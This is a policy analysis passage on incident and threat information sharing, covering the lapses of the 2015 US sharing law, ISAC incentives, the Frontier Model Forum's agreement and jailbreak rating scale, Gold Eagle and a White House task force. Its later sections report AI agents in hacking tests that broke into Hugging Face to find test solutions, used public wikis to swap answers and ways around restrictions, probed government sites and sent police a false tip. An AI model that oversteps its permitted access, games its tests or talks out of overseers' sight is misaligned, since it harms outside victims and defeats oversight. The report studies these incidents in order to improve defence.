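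In the example of the two banks, suppose legal costs make up 4 of the 10 units that a report costs. A legal shield lowers the cost to 6, but each bank still does better by staying silent if they deal only once. If they may deal again, sharing becomes worthwhile once the chance of another round reaches 20%, rather than 33% without the shield. The shield can therefore strengthen an existing relationship, but it gives strangers no reason to start one.

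Congress gave the law a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods:

| Dates | Status of the protections |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 January 2026 | In force under a first extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Until 30 September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
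| Until 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

President Donald Trump signed that stopgap on 2 September, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026). A longer renewal has broad support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds want a ten-year extension without added provisions.

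Supporters hope to renew the law through the annual defence bill. The version that the House of Representatives passed on 22 July 2026 would extend it through 2035. Section 1706 of that version would also define AI and require the government to keep a system for sharing indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's bill had stalled a week earlier in a 50–46 procedural vote, over Iran and the level of spending. Negotiators were still working on a joint text when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* came out in November. As the December deadline approached, Congress had not agreed on overall spending either, and the White House had already sent its requests for another stopgap, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be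 Cut’*.

If companies share because the law protects them, they should have shared less during the six weeks when that protection lapsed. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension. That is one person's impression, and the alliance's members are security companies that use shared indicators in the products they sell, so they have more reason to keep sharing than a hospital does.

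Industry groups argue the opposite. On 1 November 2026, 35 associations told congressional negotiators that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the law provides. In July, several associations had warned that a lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws, according to Federal News Network. These groups were lobbying for renewal, so they had a reason to stress the danger. They also gave no figures from the two earlier lapses to support their predictions of harm.

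There seem to be no public figures on how the lapses affected sharing. The law required inspectors general to report on sharing every two years, but only until 30 September 2025, the day before the first lapse. Even the AIS totals might not have settled the question, because one company supplied more than 80% of the indicators in 2024 and a drop in submissions from the others would barely have changed the totals.

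Better data might still have shown little change. Six weeks is a short time for a company to rewrite its procedures, and many lawyers probably expected Congress to restore the protections, as it did. The first lapse also coincided with a government shutdown and began just after the Multi-State ISAC lost the last of its federal funding, so any of the three could have caused a fall in sharing that autumn.

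AIS lost 65% of its participants between 2020 and 2024, while the law protecting companies that share information was fully in force, so legal protection was not enough to keep them. FS-ISAC had been running for 16 years before the law existed, so some groups can operate without that protection. The protection therefore matters for companies whose decision to share depends on legal risk. Experts told the Government Accountability Office that uncertainty about liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. Nobody knows how many such companies there are, but the protection costs the government little, so it is worth keeping even if there are few.

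In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which had let officials and company executives discuss incidents in groups with some protection from antitrust and regulatory trouble. Fifteen months later it set up a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), whose charter leaves out the liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly about weaknesses.

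The loss of CIPAC may matter more than either lapse of the 2015 sharing law. That law covers indicators and defensive measures, which members can most easily share without revealing much about themselves. Executives need more reassurance before they tell competitors and officials which of their systems they can't defend. People have complained about both the lapses and the end of CIPAC, but no one has counted the conversations that didn't take place as a result.

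Congress has also tried compulsion, which would make everyone better off in Gordon and colleagues' model. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, and the White House has been reviewing the text since 1 October 2026. Companies will have to report only to the government, so other defenders will benefit only if CISA quickly turns the reports into useful warnings, which AIS struggled to do.

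### What keeps some circles going

Members of a small circle are more likely to notice when someone stops contributing. If ten members each write one report a month and one stops, the others each lose a ninth of the reports they receive, and they will probably ask why. In a circle of 300, they would each lose only a third of one percent. A small circle can also more easily agree to stop sending reports to a member who doesn't contribute, and the threat of being cut off makes it worthwhile to keep sharing. However, small circles leave out most of the defenders who need the information.

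People share more readily with those they know. Gordon and colleagues left such informal exchanges out of their model, calling them useful but noting that they "tend to be unpredictable and ephemeral". When an analyst changes jobs, the old employer may lose the relationship. Regular calls and meetings make a group less dependent on any one friendship, because a newcomer can meet the other members without an introduction from the person who left.

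Contributors also need to hear what happened to their reports. A bank that learns its warning helped another member find an intruder can justify the time spent to the manager who approved it. AIS was poorly placed to provide this feedback because it removed the source's name and some of its recipients didn't record what they received. A centre can withhold a contributor's name from other members and still tell the contributor how many of them found a match.

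Paid analysts can do much of the work that members avoid, such as turning a rough account into a usable alert, removing the victim's details and following up with members who promised more information. Volunteers struggle to keep this up. In the COVID-19 coalition, reviewers fell behind and most members gradually stopped taking part.

Britain launched its Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership (CISP) in March 2013 with analysts at its centre. Members exchanged reports on a private online platform, and analysts from government and industry sat together in a "fusion cell" to interpret them. That design addresses the lack of context that inspectors criticised in AIS. But there seems to be no public record of CISP's yearly contributions, so it's hard to say whether its members kept sharing for longer.

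Membership fees partly solve the free-riding problem. A bank that pays FS-ISAC $50,000 a year and never submits a report still contributes, because its money pays for people who find and check information. But small members can't pay much, and a government that pays on their behalf can stop, as happened with the Multi-State ISAC.

A large member can also encourage the rest by going first. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a company that commits to sharing before its competitor joins leads the competitor to share more as well, and both earn higher profits. AIS provides weak evidence for this: in the year its dominant contributor arrived, everyone else's contributions rose from about 1.1 million to about 1.5 million, though other things may have caused the increase. The earlier loss of the federal partner is a reason for caution, because a circle that relies on one generous member can lose most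 of its information when that member leaves.

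## The sharing channels AI developers have built

AI developers have incident details that older sharing groups rarely handled, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that make an AI model ignore its safety rules. One example is a disguised request that gets the model to write attack code. Only the developer can repair the model on its servers, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's. Publishing it would show every attacker what to try. The leading companies now share such details privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund. The US government has started or promised several other channels.

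### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 with a mandate to build trusted ways of sharing safety information among companies, governments and others. Its staff then spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what competitors could safely tell one another. According to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* of 28 March 2025, every member signed the resulting voluntary agreement. The pilot participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

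Anything they share must fall into one of three categories. The last column of the table gives a likely use for each.

| Category | The forum's examples | What another developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs crafted to mislead a model, data poisoning (planting harmful material in training data) | Try the same trick on its own model and train the model to resist it |
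| Threats | Possible attackers, their routes of attack, indicators | Search its own accounts and logs for the same attackers |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, or to act on its own | Test its own models for the same ability before release |

ISACs have long handled material like the first two categories. Information about capabilities of concern is less familiar, because it covers what a member's own product can do rather than what an attacker did to the member. It is also commercially sensitive, since a method that makes a model dangerously good at attacking software may also make it better at ordinary programming.

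The forum therefore restricts how firms use what they receive, which the Traffic Light Protocol doesn't do. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief, set out nine permitted uses:

- detecting threats and profiling attackers
- making models safer during development, for example by generating training examples that close a known safety gap
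- preparing plans for responding to incidents
- evaluating models, including by having testers attack them
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access
- finding and repairing weaknesses in the firm's own systems

Nearly every entry in the forum's list limits use of the shared information to safety and security. This limit is easy to apply to a jailbreak but harder to apply to a capability. Suppose one firm reports that its model became much better at breaking into networks after a change in training. A competitor may test its own model for the same ability, but its engineers will also have learned that the change works, and they will still know this when they return to commercial projects. The issue brief describes no audit or penalty for misuse, so a firm with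 such a discovery has a good reason to share the result without the method.

The forum says its "legal and technical architecture" protects intellectual property and keeps members within antitrust law, but describes it only in general terms. The narrow categories are probably part of it. Competitors risk breaking antitrust law if they discuss prices, customers or release plans, and a short list of permitted subjects makes it easier for a lawyer to stop a conversation that goes off the list.

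### What members have achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their safety work. The forum also used the agreement to write guidance on "dual-use prompts", biology or cybersecurity requests that may come from a researcher or a criminal, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. Its May brief called the first year's results "promising" and credited the sharing with concrete improvements across member firms.

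Neither publication gives the number of reports, describes a warning that stopped an attack, or includes any outside check. Outsiders can't tell whether all six firms contribute. This matters because Automated Indicator Sharing came to depend on a single company, which came to light only through the inspector general's figures. The forum could publish how many reports it received, how many firms sent them and how long repairs took without revealing any jailbreaks.

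The most specific example predates the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the forum arranged briefings for researchers at the other firms. The briefings helped competitors react quickly, but they didn't keep much secret because both companies made the material public.

There are still good reasons to expect the channel to work, since its members are rich companies with security staff, and each can often protect all its customers at once. When OpenAI blocks a jailbreak on its own servers, its customers are safer without having to read an alert, as Cloudflare's were during Heartbleed. This doesn't help people who run a downloadable model on their own computers, because the developer can't fix those copies.

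The forum's weaker point is its coverage. In February it planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading developers. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the forum's executive director's statement to a House subcommittee on 4 June, still listed the same six members. SpaceX and Nvidia, which are not among the six, have since signed a White House accord on AI safety. Nobody knows whether attackers who fail against members move on to companies outside the forum, but they have an obvious incentive to do so.

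### Sharing about copied models

A company can train a new AI model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. They object to what they call adversarial distillation, in which an outsider violates their terms of service by sending their model huge numbers of questions to build a low-cost imitation.

In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect such copying. The report relied on people familiar with the matter, and Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment, but OpenAI confirmed its own part on the record. That makes this the best-confirmed use of the channel, though nobody has described a case in which sharing through it led to anyone being caught.

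Pooling incident details should help because each company sees only the questions sent to its own model. If Anthropic blocks a group of accounts, their owner can open new ones at Google, where staff have to notice the pattern for themselves. A list of the blocked accounts' payment details and network addresses would help them start looking, as long as the owner kept using the same ones.

The safety concern, as Meserole described it to the subcommittee, is that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and anyone can then misuse a copy if its maker releases it openly. The companies also have money at stake. One person who described US officials' findings to the newspaper said that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. The three companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on it.

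According to the same report, uncertainty about antitrust law has kept this sharing limited. The companies' caution is understandable, because if the largest sellers of AI agree to refuse customers who are also competitors, a court may see a boycott however good the safety argument is. The 2015 sharing law gives some antitrust protection to firms that exchange information about cyber threats, but a paying customer who sends too many queries may not count as a cyber threat. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

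### A scale for rating jailbreaks

A repository of jailbreaks is hard to use if nobody knows which ones matter. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the forum has drafted a Jailbreak Rating Framework to sort them. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft before then. The framework is based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security staff use to rate software flaws. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3.

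| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing tools offer | The model is about as capable at cyberattacks as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works for one action or target and can't be adapted | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
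| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of computing, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. The final rating, from low to critical, is based on the sum of the four scores, but the capability gain score limits how low or high the rating can be.

In an invented example, jailbreak A scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for each of the other three criteria, a total of 9. Jailbreak B scores 3 for gain, 2 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery, a total of 6. Simple addition would rank A higher even though it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, but the ceiling should put B first.

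The same scores could help members decide what to keep private. Jailbreak A is easy to find, so keeping it secret protects almost nobody. Jailbreak B is the strongest case for sharing only among vetted members, because it is dangerous and few people are likely to have found it yet.

The scale's baseline moves, so a jailbreak's rating can fall from 3 to 0 because other tools have caught up. This keeps attention on what is new, but a jailbreak rated low in 2028 could be one that would have caused alarm in 2026. The forum itself stresses that a zero doesn't mean harmless. Rating a jailbreak also requires knowing what the model can do without safeguards, and the developer usually knows this best. Companies would then be rating their own failures unless outside testers got the same access.

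Anthropic proposed a very similar scale in July 2026, after an incident that made its Claude Fable 5 model temporarily unavailable. As a founding member, it may have helped write the forum's version, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm this.

### The AI-ISAC and CISA's playbook

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the Department of Homeland Security, the national cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre to set up an AI-ISAC. It would share information on AI security threats across all critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

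On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo on the centre was still circulating among agencies, and he had no launch date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he described the draft as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options. He said that officials didn't want to duplicate what companies already had, and he hoped to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel a need to build a parallel group. The Frontier Model Forum's members had signed their information-sharing agreement almost a year earlier.

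By early December there seemed to be no public sign that the centre had opened or which option the government preferred. Andersen had become CISA's acting director by August, so inattention from the agency's leadership can't be the only cause of the delay. The end of CIPAC, which had protected talks between officials and executives, may have made the centre harder to design, though nobody has given that as a reason.

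In January 2025 CISA released an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook explains how partners can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, which protections apply and what CISA will do with a report. It does not create a new sharing group. Organisations outside the partnership can apply by email to join. CISA asked partners for feedback, but there seem to be no public figures on how many have used the playbook.

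### Gold Eagle and flaws that AI finds

AI models can now find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can repair them. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told the Treasury and CISA to create a clearinghouse for these flaws, and the White House announced it in July as Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that Gold Eagle could coordinate repairs but not order companies to make them. The government had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

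CISA and the Treasury put the system into service in August. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes it as an extra entrance to the process that CERTs already use:

1. Someone submits a flaw that an AI tool has found.
2. Gold Eagle checks the report and merges duplicates.
3. A report that meets the rules for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, the online platform of the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's home.
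4. The case then follows CISA's established standards for coordinated disclosure.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. The legal commentary site Mondaq advises people who find flaws by traditional means to still report them directly to VINCE, and companies under attack to use the usual incident-reporting channels. It also advises companies to check whether the 2015 sharing law covers everything they do through Gold Eagle, and to review the contract terms in case it doesn't.

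The main problem is volume. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, who runs vulnerability management at CISA, said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Even 200,000 would be more than four times the roughly 46,700 cases CERT/CC had handled since 1993, as counted in the study of its emails. At ten minutes each, just sorting 200,000 cases by hand would take about 33,000 hours, or a year's work for 18 or 19 people. Gazlay therefore wants AI to sort the reports, and he said that most flaws "can be safely ignored".

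Sorting flaws doesn't repair them, though. CERT/CC's emails show that each additional maker adds to the work, and no program can make a company answer. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that experts thought the government's promises overblown, but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to repair first. That seems about right, provided the sorting is good. Gazlay said his team used a leading AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only interrupt a program, into one that let an attacker run code. A system that sorted the flaw by its first description would have put it near the bottom.

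Duplicate reports may turn out to be the most useful thing Gold Eagle collects. If five people using commercial AI tools report the same flaw within a month, an attacker with a similar tool can probably find it too, so a long embargo protects very little. CERT/CC could shorten its deadlines for such flaws. But a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software would also be far more useful to an intruder than most of what members exchange at an ISAC, and DHS had discovered the break-in at its own information network only weeks before the White House announced Gold Eagle.

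### Reporting to the White House task force

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials, in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of companies' test environments. Developers often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

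A month later their tone was milder. At a meeting on 12 November, Michael reported progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The members also discussed how banks, energy firms and others could report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News relayed in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that an official had told Bloomberg the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, perhaps longer. The official reasoned that the agencies' old criteria for acting against companies might discourage companies from sharing information.

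AI developers are not required to use these channels. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported in November that the administration had announced no mandatory reporting, and that it might face more pressure once Democrats took control of Congress in January. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September is also voluntary, and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report on that meeting, gives no date for a reporting standard.

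Two other efforts overlap with this one. In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, joined Canada, France and four other countries in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", and promised early warnings among other things. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it, and that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies also want to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. That body could decide what counts as an incident worth reporting, though it wouldn't be a sharing channel itself.

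### The channels compared

| Channel | Who may join | What they share | Who sees it | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six member firms | Flaws in AI models, threats, capabilities of concern | The members | OpenAI's confirmation that it shares on model copying, and the forum's general statements |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | Threats to and from AI | Probably AI firms, agencies and infrastructure operators | None, as it does not seem to exist yet |
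| CISA's AI playbook | Partners in CISA's collaborative | Incidents and weaknesses in AI systems | CISA and those it passes reports to | No public figures |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators and others who report flaws | Software flaws that AI tools find | The agencies and affected makers, later the public | In service since August, with no public count of flaws repaired |
| Task force's reporting system | AI developers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks | The US government | Still under construction in November |
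| IT-ISAC and other existing ISACs | Companies in each industry | Attacks that use AI, among other threats | Members, and other ISACs through their national council | IT-ISAC's own account of frequent discussions |

### A new centre, existing ones or a government hub

The best argument against an AI-ISAC comes from the IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre since 2001. According to its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and there is no ISAC for phishing. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, know their own industries and exchange warnings with one another, and the government can already send them whatever it knows. The IT-ISAC has an interest in this, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A hospital needs to know how to spot a fraudulent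 email, and it makes little difference whether a person or a model wrote it.

The argument is much weaker for attacks on AI models themselves. A bank's security staff can't fix a jailbreak in a model that another company runs, and most members of an industry ISAC would have no use for the details. The few companies that can use them can already share them through the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole also prefers existing channels to new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships is faster.

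In a government fusion centre, officials and company analysts would work on reports side by side, as in the "fusion cell" of Britain's CISP. Unlike the forum or the ISACs, the centre could combine a developer's report with secret intelligence and then warn operators in every industry, including those that belong to no group. The closest effort now under way is the task force's reporting system, though it sends information mainly in one direction.

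Companies may say less to a body that can punish them. The task force's leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and the commission took steps towards legal action against AI companies within days of the White House accord, according to Shorouk News. President Clinton's 1998 directive set out a model with no regulatory or policing role to avoid this problem. A year's relief from liability would help, but a company that finds a serious fault in its model will want to know what happens after the year ends.

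The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. In its May brief, it argued that firms should have to report only incidents that meet a precise threshold, and that near misses belong in voluntary channels. It reasoned that firms would tell a sharing group less if doing so could trigger a duty to report, which is probably true. But the arrangement would also suit the forum's members, who would decide among themselves which near misses to keep from the public. Several of them were slow to disclose the incidents of 2026.

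It is just as uncertain who would run a government hub. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that urged the government to name AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, which would give the industry access to federal services and tools. By November, CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force, which experts thought could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). CISA has contacts among those operators, though its record with Automated Indicator Sharing is mixed.

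None of the three designs settles how a warning would get from an AI developer to a small organisation that might be attacked. Meserole told Congress that AI is likely to make small operators in water, energy, health care and local government more attractive targets, because attackers can automate work that was once not worth their time. If a forum member learns that a jailbreak lets novices attack the control software in water plants, the plants need to know which software is at risk and what to switch off, but they don't need the jailbreak itself. The forum currently shares only with its members, so the plants would get this warning only if a firm or an agency decided to pass it on. An AI-ISAC could pass on such warnings, but so could one analyst at the forum assigned to write a harmless version of each serious report and send it to WaterISAC and the other ISACs.

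## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

The first large test of how AI developers share incident details came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack. Over the weekend of 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) concluded that they did so to find the solutions to the hacking test.

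### Who told whom

Hugging Face gave the first public notice in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement. It promised to contact any affected partners and customers directly and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords.

OpenAI discovered its own part in the Hugging Face break-in during a private exchange with the company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, pieced together the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, apparently to ask whether it was among the victims. Three days later, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials the agents had obtained, and learned that it had already done so because of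 the break-in. OpenAI went public the next day.

Disclosures continued into the autumn. The July dates below come mainly from the companies, and most later ones come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Private or public |
|---|---|---|
| By 8 July | OpenAI told the software company JFrog about a flaw that its agents had exploited | Private |
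| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Public |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Private |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this | Public |
| By 28 July | OpenAI was notifying the owners of other services where agents had used exposed credentials | Private, with a public count |
| 30 July | Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations during tests | Public, but the organisations stayed unnamed |
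| 5 August | Meta announced a similar case | Public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers published reports on the Hugging Face attack | Public |
| 4 September | Independent researchers reported that agents had taken over a German wiki | Public |
| 10 September | OpenAI told Services Australia that an agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June | Private until 24 September |
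| 18 September | Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May | Public, after a newspaper asked |
| 25 September | OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity on US government websites | Public |
| 28 September | The research lab Transluce told the Canadian government about two failed hacking attempts in May and June | Private for two days |
| 9 October | Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder on 18 July | Public |

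OpenAI acted quickly once it knew it had attacked Hugging Face. The wiki and the Google case are less flattering, because the public learned about them from researchers and a newspaper.

### What outsiders found afterwards

AI agents used DseWiki, an old German site for programmers that anyone can edit, to swap answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. According to Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd came across the site in late August and counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. The agents' names, the computers they connected from and repeated visits by OpenAI employees all pointed to OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. On 5 September the company acknowledged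 that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported.

Other investigators found more sites within days, though they disagreed on how many. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, compared the findings of six individuals and groups. Everyone they spoke to put the number above ten. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group had credible finds on 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that most of the new sites had only a handful of posts.

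Most of these sites were small. They included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers and a hobbyists' site about text editing. Two universities' link shorteners were also on the list. The activity was closer to spam than to hacking, but DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria who hosts six of the affected wikis, said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

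*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added to the list of affected governments. It used public web records to identify failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Canada's national archive. Agents had also aggressively probed other sites, including those of the White House and five American states. The researchers found no case in these records of an agent reaching non-public information, and they couldn't confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI.

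### Did publication lead to these finds?

News of the Hugging Face attack prompted the search that found the wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes the appendix to the researchers' report, where they write that they went looking for agents "in the wake of the Hugging Face attack". They could know about that attack only because the two companies had made it public. Somebody might have found the wiki anyway, since its edit history was open to all. Willison quotes nothing to suggest that the researchers needed Hugging Face's technical details, so the announcement alone may have been enough.

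The link between the wiki report and the further websites is even clearer. The researchers published their data, and Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, told Axios that he had given it to his own AI agent to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. Many of the investigators Reuters spoke to had also found text from the wiki repeated word for word on other sites.

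The evidence for the government websites is weaker. Cable and colleagues worked mostly from records that Transluce had gathered itself. The wiki find may still have helped them say who was responsible, because two of the cases resembled a group of agents that other researchers had already linked to OpenAI, according to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*.

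Publication also helped defenders prepare for future attacks. The security company Elastic matched each stage of Hugging Face's published timeline to detection rules that its customers can switch on. The gain was modest, because Elastic sells those rules and wrote that they already covered such behaviour, but it reached people far outside any group of AI companies.

### What a circle of developers would have reached

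Suppose OpenAI had told only the five other companies that share information through the Frontier Model Forum. They could have searched their own test records for similar behaviour, and they had good reason to, because the same outside company, Irregular, had run the tests in which Google's, Meta's and Anthropic's models attacked outsiders. Irregular's spokesperson said that Meta's case involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Vetted groups are good at passing on warnings about this kind of problem. If one developer had noticed the fault and warned the others privately in May, they could have checked their own tests then.

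A circle that included Hugging Face might also have led to a faster response. Hugging Face had already extracted indicators from the attack when it published its notice on 16 July, and OpenAI's agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. A private channel for comparing indicators could have saved up to three days if somebody at OpenAI had recognised them.

But almost none of the victims would have heard anything, because the chemistry teacher, the Polish technology workers, Leitner, the universities and the governments are all outside the forum. GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, comes closest to being an exception. An ISAC for banks can at least guess that the next target will be a bank, but general-purpose AI can cause harm in many settings and to many kinds of people, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose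 AI* (2025) points out, so nobody can draw up the membership list in advance.

The forum covers most of the leading models but hardly any of the people who build on them or are harmed by their mistakes. Hugging Face is in the second group. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Staff used GLM-5.2 instead, which they could download and run on their own machines. Afterwards OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. The advice to settle sharing agreements before an intrusion also applies to access programmes like this one. Early admission may help a company under attack more than another alert would.

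Publication does not reach every small owner either, since few hobbyists read OpenAI's blog. Direct messages should work better, but none of the owners of the obscure sites Reuters listed replied to its reporters. Contacting the hosting companies is more promising, since one email to Leitner would have covered six wikis.

OpenAI opened its records to a few trusted outsiders. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, state that their review covered 26 June to 13 July and that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune (2026) gave an even shorter period, beginning on 7 July. Either way, the reviewers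 could hardly have found the wiki case, because nearly all of its activity took place between 24 May and 22 June. OpenAI says that the case was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in that inquiry. That may be right, but the case also shows how little vetted reviewers can find when the company decides which weeks they examine.

### Two differences from an ordinary break-in

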